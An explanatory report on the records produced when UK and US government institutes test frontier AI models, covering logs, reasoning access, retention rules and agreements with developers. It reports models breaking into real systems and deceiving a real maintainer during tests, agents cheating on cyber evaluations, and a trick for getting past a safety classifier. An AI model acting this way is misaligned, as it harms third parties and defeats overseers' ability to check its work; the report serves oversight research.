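# Who holds the logs when governments test frontier AI models

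## What records does a government test of a frontier model produce?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models. Several governments run institutes that test these models for dangerous abilities, in some cases before the developer releases them (pre-deployment testing). The two most prominent are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Each test leaves records: the text the model wrote, the commands it issued, and the traces those commands left on a computer. If a model misbehaves during a test, these records are the main evidence of what it did and why. The institute holds some of them and the developer holds others, and a few are lost within minutes of the test's end.

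### The institutes and what they test

AISI started in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. Its October 2024 essay, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, describes its purpose as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. The institute offered to check developers' claims, point out weaknesses they could fix and keep government informed. It did not see itself as a certifier, because it thought the science was too young for any tester to declare a model safe.

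In April 2024, AISI agreed to test models jointly with the US AI Safety Institute, which has since become CAISI. According to AISI's list of its work, the two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. AISI also works with an Australian counterpart and the German government. It belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to work out common testing practices.

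In 2024 AISI mainly tested whether models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, how they might affect society, whether they could act autonomously, and how strong developers' safeguards were. It has since added tests of how models behave when nobody is trying to misuse them, such as whether a model would sabotage safety research.

The records depend on the type of test. A test with exam-style questions produces a record of each question, answer and grade. Agent evaluations produce far more. An agent is a model connected to software that gives it tools, such as a command line, and lets it work through a task over many steps. AISI often sets these tasks as "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system.

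Pre-deployment tests also have limited time. In its 2024 essay, AISI described light automated tests that take a few days, fuller ones that take a week or two, and several weeks of expert work where earlier results looked worrying. Testers on that schedule probably leave most of their software's logging settings unchanged, so the defaults affect what gets recorded.

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate programs that scan prompts and outputs for signs of misuse. When a classifier blocks a request, testers can't see what the model would have done for someone who got past it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), on a July 2026 test in which models acted against real people and organisations, describes the usual set-up for AISI's cyber tests at the time. AISI gave the agents open internet access, as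 a human attacker would have, and had the developers' cyber classifiers turned off. The model in such a test therefore differs from the one the public can use, so a record of the exact differences is part of the evidence.

### One run, step by step

A run is one attempt by a model at one test task, from the first prompt until it stops. Software called the harness gives the model the task, carries out its tool calls and writes the log. AISI's harness is Inspect, a framework it wrote for its own tests and released as open source in April 2024.

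Before the model receives anything, the harness builds a sandbox, the isolated machines in which the model will act. According to *Sandboxing*, a page of AISI's Inspect documentation, the harness starts one or more containers (lightweight virtual computers) or full virtual machines, copies the task's files into them and runs a set-up script. Each run gets its own sandbox so that runs cannot interfere with one another.

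The harness then sends a request to the developer's API, the interface that lets outside software use a model on the developer's servers. The request contains the instructions, a list of available tools and some settings. The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay with the developer.

On those servers, the model usually reasons first, writing text for itself, and then produces a tool call. The call is structured text that names a function and gives its arguments, such as a function for running shell commands and the command to run. The harness reads the call and runs the command inside the sandbox, since the model executes nothing itself. It then adds the command's output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the API. The model reads the result, reasons again and issues its next call.

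The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on messages, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), time or cost. An error or an operator can also stop it. A grader, which may be a simple text match or another model with a marking scheme, then scores the attempt. When the whole task has finished, the harness deletes the sandbox.

### What an Inspect log contains

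Inspect writes one log file per task, and a single file can hold many runs. According to AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect saves the file by default in a folder called "logs" under the directory where the tester launched the test. Testers can save it to cloud storage instead, which AISI calls more permanent and secure. The files can grow to several gigabytes.

The core of the file is the transcript, the ordered record of a run's prompts, model outputs, tool calls and results. Inspect stores it both as a conversation and as a list of timed events. AISI's *inspect_ai.event* defines the event types. A model event holds the messages sent to the model, the tools available to it, the settings and the reply. A tool event holds the function called, its arguments, the result and any error. A sandbox event holds the command sent to the sandbox, its exit code and its output. The tool and sandbox events together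 make up the tool-call log, which records each command or request the model issued and what came back.

That log has gaps. Inspect cuts the input and output in a sandbox event to 100 lines. A tool event keeps more of the result and, if the harness shortened the text, records how many bytes it removed. Output can also be lost before logging. When a command prints more than 10 megabytes, the built-in sandboxes keep only the end of the output and still report success, and AISI warns users not to expect an error message. An investigator who finds a successful command with a short output therefore cannot conclude that the command printed nothing else.

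The file also stores the harness configuration, which consists of the task, its arguments, the limits, the sandbox settings and the software package versions. AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the field-by-field reference, lists the exact commit (saved version) of the test's source code and a marker for whether the tester's copy had uncommitted changes. The marker doesn't show what those changes were. A tester can extract the configuration from an old log and use it to rerun the test.

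The second test may still differ from the first. The publisher of Inspect's default container image, "python:3.12-bookworm", can update the image without changing its name, so a sandbox created in October may contain different software from one created in July. To prevent this, testers have to pin the image by its digest, a fingerprint of its contents.

Model version and sampling settings raise a similar difficulty. The log gives the model's name as the tester entered it, which doesn't identify the exact weights. Some names are aliases that always point to the newest version, and others are code names for unreleased models. However, one field lists "fallbacks", when a model other than the requested one produced the reply.

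Sampling settings control how a model picks among likely next tokens. The best known, temperature, sets how random the choice is. Because of this randomness, the same prompt can lead to quite different runs. Testers control less of this with recent models than they used to. AISI's *Reasoning* notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rejects a temperature setting, so Inspect drops it and prints a warning. If the tester doesn't set a reasoning effort, the developer's default applies, which is medium for GPT-6 Astra and high for Anthropic's Mythos 5. The request then contains no effort value, so anyone who reads the log later has to find out what the default was when the test was run.

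The graders' scores are the last and most compact part of the log. They can mislead without the rest of it, because a pass looks the same whether the agent solved the challenge or found a way around it. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Scores can also change after the run, for example when a tester finds a bug in the grader. Inspect's editing functions keep the original score and record an author and a reason for each change. But AISI also documents how to load a log, alter it and write it back without using those functions, so the edit history may not include every change. Proving that a log is unaltered requires evidence from outside the file, such as a copy that someone else holds.

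### What lies outside the log

The largest gap concerns the model's reasoning. Raw reasoning is the full text a model writes before it answers or acts. Summarised reasoning is a shorter version that another model writes and API users see instead.

*Thinking*, from Anthropic's API documentation, states that no setting returns the raw text of the model's reasoning. Callers can ask for a summary, but the Claude 5 models return an empty field by default. At every step of the run, the harness also receives an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. It cannot read this copy but must send it back unchanged with the next tool result so that the model can continue its reasoning.

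OpenAI's arrangement is much the same, according to its *Reasoning models* documentation. Callers can opt in to summaries and can receive encrypted reasoning, but never the raw text. They can see how many tokens the reasoning used, which in the documentation's example was 1,024 of the 1,186 the model produced. These terms apply to the standard API, and a state institute may negotiate others.

Inspect captures the full text of a model's reasoning when the model writes it openly, as many with freely downloadable weights do. It stores whatever it receives in the same kind of "reasoning" block, so one log may contain a model's full reasoning while another that looks the same contains only a summary written by a different model.

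Inspect also doesn't fully record the environment state, meaning the files, processes, memory, traffic and configuration of the test machines and network during a run. It logs only what passes through its own interface to the sandbox. If the agent starts a script that runs in the background for an hour, downloads files and launches other programs, the log will contain only the command that started the script and whatever it printed back to the agent. To preserve the rest, which exists only on the machine, a tester needs a snapshot, a copy of the disk or memory at one moment. The Inspect log has no field for one.

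Inspect automatically removes the sandbox's containers, images and networks when a task is complete, so a tester who later learns that a run went wrong can no longer examine them. Testers can turn off the clean-up when they start a run, an option AISI offers so that developers can open a shell in the container for debugging.

Network traffic needs its own recorder, and the tester has to know where to put it. Inspect cuts the container off from the network by default, but a custom network configuration replaces that default and lets the container reach the internet unless the configuration forbids it. Some tools, including web search, run outside the sandbox, so a recorder on the sandbox's connection would miss their traffic.

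The developer has API request records, which are its own copies of the requests it received and the replies it sent. Inspect can keep raw copies too, but to save storage, by default it keeps only the first few requests and replies for each model, plus any that ended in an error. Each request repeats the whole conversation so far, so if each of *N* steps adds an amount *a* of text, the requests together contain *a* × *N*(*N* + 1)/2. For 500 steps, that is 125,250 times *a*, although the conversation itself is only 500 times *a* long. Recent versions of Inspect store repeated messages once and compress the file better. AISI reports that these changes have made logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller.

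How long the developer keeps its copies depends on the contract. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, according to documentation quoted in Physea Labs' *How long do vendors keep your data* (2026). Some customers have zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep their prompts and outputs. Under Anthropic's version, the company stops storing them once it has sent the reply, except to meet legal duties or combat misuse, according to its *API and data retention*. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

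Classifier flags can be kept longer than any other record. When a classifier flags a conversation as a breach of Anthropic's usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. A test run with the classifiers switched off, so that testers can see the model's full ability, presumably produces no flags. It would then lack one of the few records that the developer creates on its own initiative.

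### A run of 500 tool calls

The table gives illustrative sizes and counts for a hypothetical run in which an agent works on a cyber challenge for six hours and makes 500 tool calls. Each call adds about 3 kilobytes of text to the conversation. The last column assumes Inspect's default settings and the retention terms described above.

| Record | Where it comes into being | Size in this run | How soon it disappears unless someone saves it |
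|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Harness | 1.5 MB | Lasts as long as the log file; a crash can cost the latest steps |
| Tool-call log | Harness | 500 calls, 12 with shortened output | Lasts as long as the log file; the missing output is lost at once, unless the command also saved it in the sandbox |
| Raw reasoning | Developer's servers | 300,000 tokens | With the developer's request records; under zero data retention, presumably once each reply has gone out |
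| Summarised reasoning | Developer's servers, from a second model | 40,000 tokens, or none if the tester did not ask for it | Lasts as long as the log file |
| Network traffic | Sandbox connection and the harness's own connection | 2 GB | Immediately, unless a recorder is running |
| Machine state | Sandbox | 20 GB of disk, 4 GB of memory | Memory changes by the second; disk and memory both go at clean-up, minutes after the task ends |
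| Harness configuration | Harness | A few kilobytes | Lasts as long as the log file; unsaved code changes last until someone overwrites them |
| Model version and sampling settings | Harness (what the tester asked for) and developer (what the model ran with) | A few lines | The request stays in the log; the developer can change its defaults at any time |
| API request records | Harness and developer | 376 MB for all 500 requests in full | Harness: only the first few, plus errors, ever reach the log. Developer: up to 30 days, or not at all under zero data retention |
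| Classifier flags | Developer's servers | 9 flags, or none with classifiers off | Up to seven years for scores, two for the flagged text |
| Graders' scores | Harness, after the run | 1 score | Lasts as long as the log file |

Inspect stores unfinished runs in a temporary database, so a tester can rebuild the log after a crash. Inspect deletes these databases after a few days.

No single party automatically ends up with every record in the table. After the six-hour test, the institute has a detailed transcript, but the model's reasoning is either summarized or missing. The developer has the model and perhaps the reasoning, but it knows only about the agent actions that passed through its API, and it never had access to the machines where the commands ran. The institute could have recorded the disk, memory and network traffic during the test, but they are lost unless someone decided to record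 them before anything went wrong.

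## Who holds each record, and what can the other side see?

Which party holds a record depends mostly on whose computers ran the test. A party has custody of a record if it possesses the record and can keep, delete, copy or disclose it. A party can see a record without having custody. For example, a developer's servers may process an agent's command, but the developer may have no copy of it a month later.

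### Four ways to host a test

The institute appears most often to run the harness and sandbox itself and call the model through the developer's API. This arrangement is also the best documented. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described it in their joint report on OpenAI's o1, which they tested for a limited period before its release. Their software ran o1's commands in their own container. AISI used the same arrangement for its July 2026 cyber test, in which seven models made 122 attempts on virtual machines inside its research environment.

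The institute then holds the transcript and the machine state, and can delete either. The developer holds the weights, and the model generates its raw reasoning on the developer's servers. The developer also decides how long the model stays available, so an institute can end up with a complete transcript of a model it can no longer run. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 but had to use the released version for one comparison because of availability problems.

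Sometimes a government tester reaches a developer's model through a cloud company. In the o1 evaluation, the institutes listed a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of their comparison models, under its name on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models. According to Anthropic's retention terms, Amazon is the data processor for requests sent through Bedrock. An investigator who wants copies of such requests may therefore need to ask Amazon rather than Anthropic.

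The developer could instead run both the model and the sandbox. The accounts of the o1, alignment and cyber tests don't describe this arrangement, so for state testing it is only a possibility. Anthropic sells something similar to ordinary customers. Its Managed Agents service normally keeps each session's transcript until the customer deletes it, and its code execution tool keeps container data for up to 30 days.

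A state test like this would leave the developer with the transcript, the reasoning, the machine state and the weights. The institute would have only what the developer let it export, and might have no independent copy to check the developer's version against. The developer would also see more of the test itself. In the o1 evaluation, AISI kept 32 of its 47 cyber challenges private. The prompts for such challenges pass through the API anyway, but the target machines and the grader normally stay with the institute.

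The opposite arrangement puts the weights on government-controlled machines, which might be classified. The institute would then hold every record, including the raw reasoning, because the model would generate it on the institute's own hardware. The institute could delete all of these records, and the developer would see only what the institute chose to share. An institute doesn't need the developer's permission to do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download. UK AISI has tested two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, though it could have accessed them through a commercial host instead. For closed models such as Claude and GPT, the arrangement appears possible but undocumented. Developers have reason to resist it, since anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards or logs.

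A contractor can also build the test range, the simulated network that the agent attacks. In September 2026, Anthropic analysed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during the company's own pre-release tests. One contractor had built all the tests involved. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

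Anthropic had the transcripts, the raw reasoning and the weights. In July it found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It had overlooked another set of transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed some. This turned up no other case as serious.

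In the January incident, the developer held a transcript for months without knowing that the test network was open to the internet. The fault was in the contractor's environment, and presumably only the contractor could have preserved or deleted the state of those machines. A government institute that used a contractor in this way would divide its records among three parties, though Anthropic's example concerns a developer's own tests.

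### What the developer keeps, and for how long

Anthropic says that by default it does not keep the content of API requests and replies. But since 9 June 2026 it has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

"Covered Models" is Anthropic's term for models whose abilities create a higher risk if misused. As of November 2026 they were Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which share the underlying models but have stronger safeguards. The thirty-day retention rule applies on every platform that offers them. If an organisation's settings rule out retention, the API returns an error for its requests to Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, thirty days is a minimum, after which the company deletes the data automatically unless it needs the data for a safety investigation or must keep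 it by law.

Anthropic's main reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also span many sessions and accounts. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also cites stolen login details, which Anthropic finds hard to detect unless it can watch for abnormal traffic. The rule is aimed mostly at customers and intruders, although Anthropic also mentions agents that do damage on their own initiative.

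The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gave customers no way to opt out of retention. In September, as a temporary measure, Anthropic began letting eligible customers use the Fable models without retention for internal business. This doesn't apply to the Mythos models. To use those without Anthropic keeping the data, a customer needs either the company's express authorisation or enrolment in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a scheme that Anthropic planned to phase in from autumn 2026. Under the scheme, customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software analyses the data there and sends any warnings to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data.

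Anthropic's pages on the 30-day rule don't mention state institutes, and it is not publicly known whether the rule covers them. Read literally, the rule applies wherever the model is used, which would include AISI's testing of Mythos 5 in late July, seven weeks after the rule took effect. But an institute that receives models with the safeguards switched off may well have its own retention terms too.

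The rule also applies only to models on Anthropic's list, and a model is probably not yet listed when pre-deployment tests take place. Anthropic listed Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, the month it deployed the model. If an institute tested a snapshot that spring, the published rule would not have required Anthropic to keep anything.

OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for a similar period. In August 2026 it also introduced a customer-storage policy like Anthropic's, as The Stack reported. Google can hold the data even when another company made the model. If a tester reaches a Mythos-class model through Google Cloud, the retained data stays in Google's environment.

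In a state test, customer storage would give the institute control of both copies of the conversation, so the developer's copy could no longer serve as an independent check on the institute's log.

### Why the developer's copy may be hard to use

It can take much longer than 30 days to notice that something went wrong. Anthropic found the January incident about seven months later, and could do so only because it had kept the transcripts of its own evaluations. If a state institute had run that test through the API under a 30-day limit, the developer's copy would have been deleted by early March at the latest, unless it had been flagged.

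Institutes may keep their records much longer. After the July incident, AISI searched about 40,000 old transcripts containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Few people may open the developer's copy, even while it exists. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations the company retains under the 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in some circumstances, such as after an automated system flags possible harm, and a log the reviewers can't alter records each access. These controls protect customers, and a state institute with sensitive test material has good reason to want them. But they also mean a developer's alignment researcher can't simply look up last week's test. If the institute has had the cyber classifiers switched off, one likely trigger for a review is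 also missing.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had missed evaluations, especially outside ones. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of the transcripts.

API requests also don't arrive sorted into runs. This hardly matters in the simplest case, because the last request of a run contains nearly the whole conversation. But an institute may run many attempts at once from the same account, and the developer then receives their requests mixed together. Unless the harness labels each request with its run, someone has to work out from their contents which requests belong together.

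Long runs are harder still because of a technique called compaction. When a conversation grows too long for the model to read, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary, and no later request contains the original text. AISI's July test used compaction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the run in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and found that the summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. Anyone who had only the later requests would have started from a false account of the situation.

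Some tests also rewind the conversation. In the alignment case study, a second model played the user and wrote the tool call results. It could return to an earlier point and try a different approach, so one attempt could branch into several conversations with the same beginning.

Reconstruction may still be possible. Souly and colleagues at AISI rebuilt their own staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from API requests that AISI had logged. A developer would have to reconstruct an outside customer's sessions, knowing less about what the customer was doing and with perhaps only 30 days to do it.

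The developer also can't see what happens inside the sandbox. Anthropic classifies its bash tool, which lets a model issue shell commands, as running in the customer's environment, so the developer sees only the command and whatever output the harness sends back. In July, AISI's security team first noticed a problem when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't see that connection.

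Simulated tests are an exception, because they have no sandbox to inspect. In the alignment case study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented the results of the target model's tool calls, so the environment existed only as text. When GPT-5 was the target, OpenAI would have received the invented results as part of the conversation. Sonnet 4.5's instructions would have gone to whoever hosted Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic and AISI had to agree terms before researchers at both organisations could study AISI's unredacted transcripts of the July incident. That suggests Anthropic's own records weren't enough, although it may also have wanted AISI's permission to use them.

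### What the institutes have been able to see

The largest gap in the institute's records is the model's raw reasoning, because the standard API provides at most a readable summary of it. Institutes can negotiate for more, and what they have received has varied by developer, year and the purpose of the test.

The o1 report describes an early test, in which the US institute gave the model 40 public cyber challenges, with ten attempts at each and up to 100 messages per attempt. The version tested lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public release. The institute's own cyber experts read transcripts of the attempts, as did experts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency. When one institute holds the transcripts, several parts of a government may therefore be able to read them. OpenAI received the institutes' initial findings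 before the release, but findings contain much less detail than the transcripts behind them.

By 2025 the institutes had much deeper access for one kind of work, which was finding ways around developers' safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what it gave them:

- prototypes of its classifiers, before it put them into use
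- versions of its models with full protection, with none, and with levels in between
- "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions that the public version would refuse
- internal documents on the design of the safeguards, their known weaknesses and the exact content they should block
- direct access to the classifiers' scores

The developer normally keeps the scores. A tester who has them can see how close each attempt came to getting through and adjust the next one. The testers found, for instance, that they could get a prompt past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed it. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both OpenAI and Anthropic supplied non-public tools and safeguard details.

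Raw reasoning isn't on Anthropic's 2025 list, perhaps because testers who attack a classifier mostly need to know whether it blocked them. Reasoning matters much more in alignment tests, where testers want to know why a model acted as it did. Souly and colleagues had the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models in their case study, but not GPT-5's.

The difference affected what they could measure, including how often a model mentions, in its reasoning or its answers, that it might be under test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases with reasoning switched off and 36.3% with it on, and some of the additional mentions were presumably in the reasoning. They did not have GPT-5's full reasoning to search.

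In April 2026, UK AISI reported using an improved version of these tests on pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. By the autumn it also had full reasoning from OpenAI's models. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether eight models, three of them OpenAI's, would attack uninvolved third parties in 100 simulated cyber challenges. They had access to the full reasoning of all eight models.

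They still didn't collect full reasoning every time. Of their 3,300 runs, 1,000 produced only summarised reasoning, 500 from Mythos 5 and 500 from Opus 5. They used those runs to count the models' actions, which the tool calls show with or without full reasoning. To study why the models acted as they did, they ran each one another 100 times with full reasoning.

In those extra runs, when Opus 5 held back from attacking a third party, it mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5 mostly reasoned that practical obstacles stood in the way, such as being unable to register an email account, so its restraint may end once those obstacles are removed. Counts of attacks could not have shown this difference. A summary might have included it, but a reader without the original record couldn't check.

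Even with access to full reasoning, AISI lacked some of the information it wanted. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that training had favoured finishing tasks over weighing evidence, but they didn't have the training information they needed to test this. A developer can also restrict an institute's access. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of UK pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI later tested the model with access to its full reasoning.

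### Records and parties in the commonest arrangement

The table covers the case where the institute runs its own harness and sandbox and calls a closed model through the developer's standard API, with no private agreement that changes the terms.

| Record | State institute | Developer | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Has it | Can try to rebuild it from API requests while they last | Institute |
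| Tool-call log | Has it | Sees the calls the model wrote and the results the harness returned | Institute |
| Raw reasoning | Has an encrypted copy it can't read | Produces it; presumably keeps it only as long as the request records | Developer |
| Summarised reasoning | Has it if it asked for it | Produces it; presumably keeps it as long as the request records | Each party, for its own copy |
| Machine state | Has it until clean-up, or longer with a snapshot | Sees only what the harness returned as output | Institute |
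| Network traffic | Has it if a recorder was running | Sees only the requests to its own API | Institute |
| Model weights | Does not have them | Has them | Developer |
| API request records | Has a few raw copies by default | At least 30 days for Anthropic's Covered Models, up to 30 days for OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, none under zero data retention | Each party, for its own copy |
| Classifier flags and scores | Does not see the scores | Has them, if the classifiers were on | Developer |
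| Harness configuration and graders' scores | Has them | Sees only the settings included in each request | Institute |

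## What do the agreements between governments and developers say about test data?

The public texts contain almost nothing on test data. The UK government has published its memoranda with Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in full. None of the four has a term on transcripts, tool-call logs or how long to keep them. The American agreements deal with testing more directly, but the official announcement did not include their texts.

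A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a written statement of what the parties intend to do together, usually without legal force. The same parties may also have binding contracts, such as confidentiality agreements, that they never publish. If a memorandum doesn't mention a subject, that is therefore only weak evidence that the parties have no rule about it.

### The UK's memoranda with four developers

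The oldest of the four is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Peter Kyle, then science secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it on 13 February 2025. Most of it concerns public services and economic growth, and a single clause covers AISI. In it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and Anthropic say they will continue a research collaboration on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, through Anthropic's partnership with AISI. The clause doesn't mention testing before release. The memorandum has no end date.

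The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), published that June, is with a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. It mentions work with AISI only as a possibility, saying that the two sides "may" explore joint research on topics such as model risks and safeguards. Its one firm promise of model access is to people on DSIT's fellowship programmes, who are to get Cohere's latest models and expert support.

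The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) is just as loosely worded. Under it, OpenAI and the government will collaborate to understand and reduce security risks, which "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. Such a programme could sensibly include rules on test records, but the memorandum leaves open whether it will be created.

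All three documents close with nearly the same sentence, describing the memorandum as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". The last phrase means that any contract between the parties still stands.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025) is the most detailed of these agreements. It too is voluntary and non-binding, but it reads more like a contract because it names the legal parties, the Secretary of State and Google LLC, and lasts for 36 months from the last signature. Google DeepMind will give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and exchange more technical information with it, for example on signs that AI progress is speeding up.

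The memorandum doesn't define "priority technical access". The term could mean early access to the ordinary API, a version of the model without safeguards, or the full text of the model's reasoning. These kinds of access would leave an investigator with very different records.

Google DeepMind and DSIT also agreed to handle anything they share in line with privacy law, and not to process personal data between them without "an appropriate data sharing agreement". The other three memoranda have no such terms.

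The rule would matter most when a test goes wrong. If an agent stays inside a simulated network, its transcript probably contains little or no personal data. But in AISI's July 2026 test, an agent created fake identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, so that transcript presumably contains details of a real person. If a Google model did the same, AISI and Google DeepMind would need a data sharing agreement before either could give the other the unredacted transcript. If they didn't already have one, they would have to negotiate it during the incident.

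AISI has described these documents in stronger terms. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote that the memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere "all include commitments to work with AISI". That is a generous reading of the Cohere and OpenAI texts, in which nearly everything about AISI follows the word "may". It fits the Anthropic text better, although Anthropic's commitment there was to research.

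### AISI's other partnerships

AISI has a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind. *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, AISI's announcement of it, describes "shared access to data and ideas" and joint publications, beginning with work on monitoring models' written reasoning and on AI's effects on the economy. AISI presents this research as building on its existing testing of Google's models, so the shared data may not include logs or anything else from those tests. The announcement doesn't include the memorandum's text.

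Microsoft's partnership with AISI dates from May 2026. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* says it covers how to evaluate high-risk capabilities, how well safeguards work, and how conversational AI treats users in sensitive situations. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* adds that the company's new agreements with AISI and its US counterpart include joint work to test Microsoft's frontier models. Microsoft and the US body will also develop shared "frameworks, datasets, and workflows" for assessing AI systems. These datasets are most likely test material, such as prompts designed to provoke a failure, which the two organisations could share without sharing their test results.

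Sharing between the two governments is based on a memorandum agreed on 1 April 2024, which the UK government summarises in *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). The institutes intended to develop a common approach to evaluations, including the infrastructure and processes, and to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also intended to share information across all their work, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

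The mention of contracts suggests that, as early as April 2024, the governments expected private agreements, most likely those with developers, to limit what one institute could tell the other. If OpenAI gave AISI a model on condition that AISI not share the transcripts, the UK–US memorandum would not entitle the American institute to see them.

AISI's own announcement of the partnership lists shared access to models, which the summary doesn't mention. The institutes later tested o1 together, so they managed to arrange access in at least some cases, but OpenAI was a willing participant. A later technology agreement between the two countries, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, also has a clause on the two institutes. The clause covers measurement and standards, a better understanding of the most advanced models, and staff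 exchanges.

### The American agreements

CAISI made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and had renegotiated both by May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", so these agreements too are memoranda.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The main official account is *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. NIST said the older partnerships had changed to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but did not explain what that meant for any particular term. The revised agreements could give CAISI more or less control over test records than the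 2024 versions did.

NIST said the agreements let the government evaluate models both before and after release. It said CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations, some on models that the developers had not released. Developers "frequently" supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies who work on AI and national security.

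If several agencies take part in a test, each may keep its own notes or copies of the transcript, and a developer that wants the full record may not know whom to ask. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. A developer's staff would presumably need security clearance to read the logs of those tests, even though their company developed the model.

NIST also wrote that the agreements "support information-sharing" and help developers make voluntary improvements to their products. The information shared could equally be full transcripts or a briefing on the results, which is closer to what OpenAI is known to have received before it released o1.

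NIST's announcement doesn't make clear whether the agreements are binding. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the evaluations as voluntary and noted that CAISI had no permanent legal standing. Some members of Congress had drafted bills to give it that standing, but none had passed. The announcement also doesn't cover what would happen to the logs of those 40-odd evaluations if a future administration closed CAISI or merged it into another agency.

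### The terms side by side

In the table, "not stated" means the government published the full text and it has no term on the point. "Not public" means only an official announcement or summary is public, and it doesn't answer the question. The last column covers CAISI's agreements with all five developers.

| Question | UK–Anthropic (Feb 2025) | UK–Cohere (June 2025) | UK–OpenAI (July 2025) | UK–Google DeepMind (Dec 2025) | AISI–Microsoft (May 2026) | UK–US institutes (Apr 2024) | CAISI agreements (2024–2026) |
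|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | No | No | No | No | Not public | Not public; the summary lists intentions | Not public; press reports call the testing voluntary |
| What access does it grant? | Not stated | Not stated for AISI | Not stated | "Priority technical access", undefined | Joint testing of Microsoft's models; details not public | A joint test on a publicly accessible model; the rest not public | Models before and after release; details not public |
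| Who owns or keeps test outputs? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| How long do they keep them? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Must either side report incidents? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Must either side hand over logs? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; personal data needs a separate agreement | Not public | Not public; sharing is subject to laws and contracts | Not public |
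| Who reviews publications? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| How does it end? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | After 36 months; early exit not stated | Not public | Not public | Not public |

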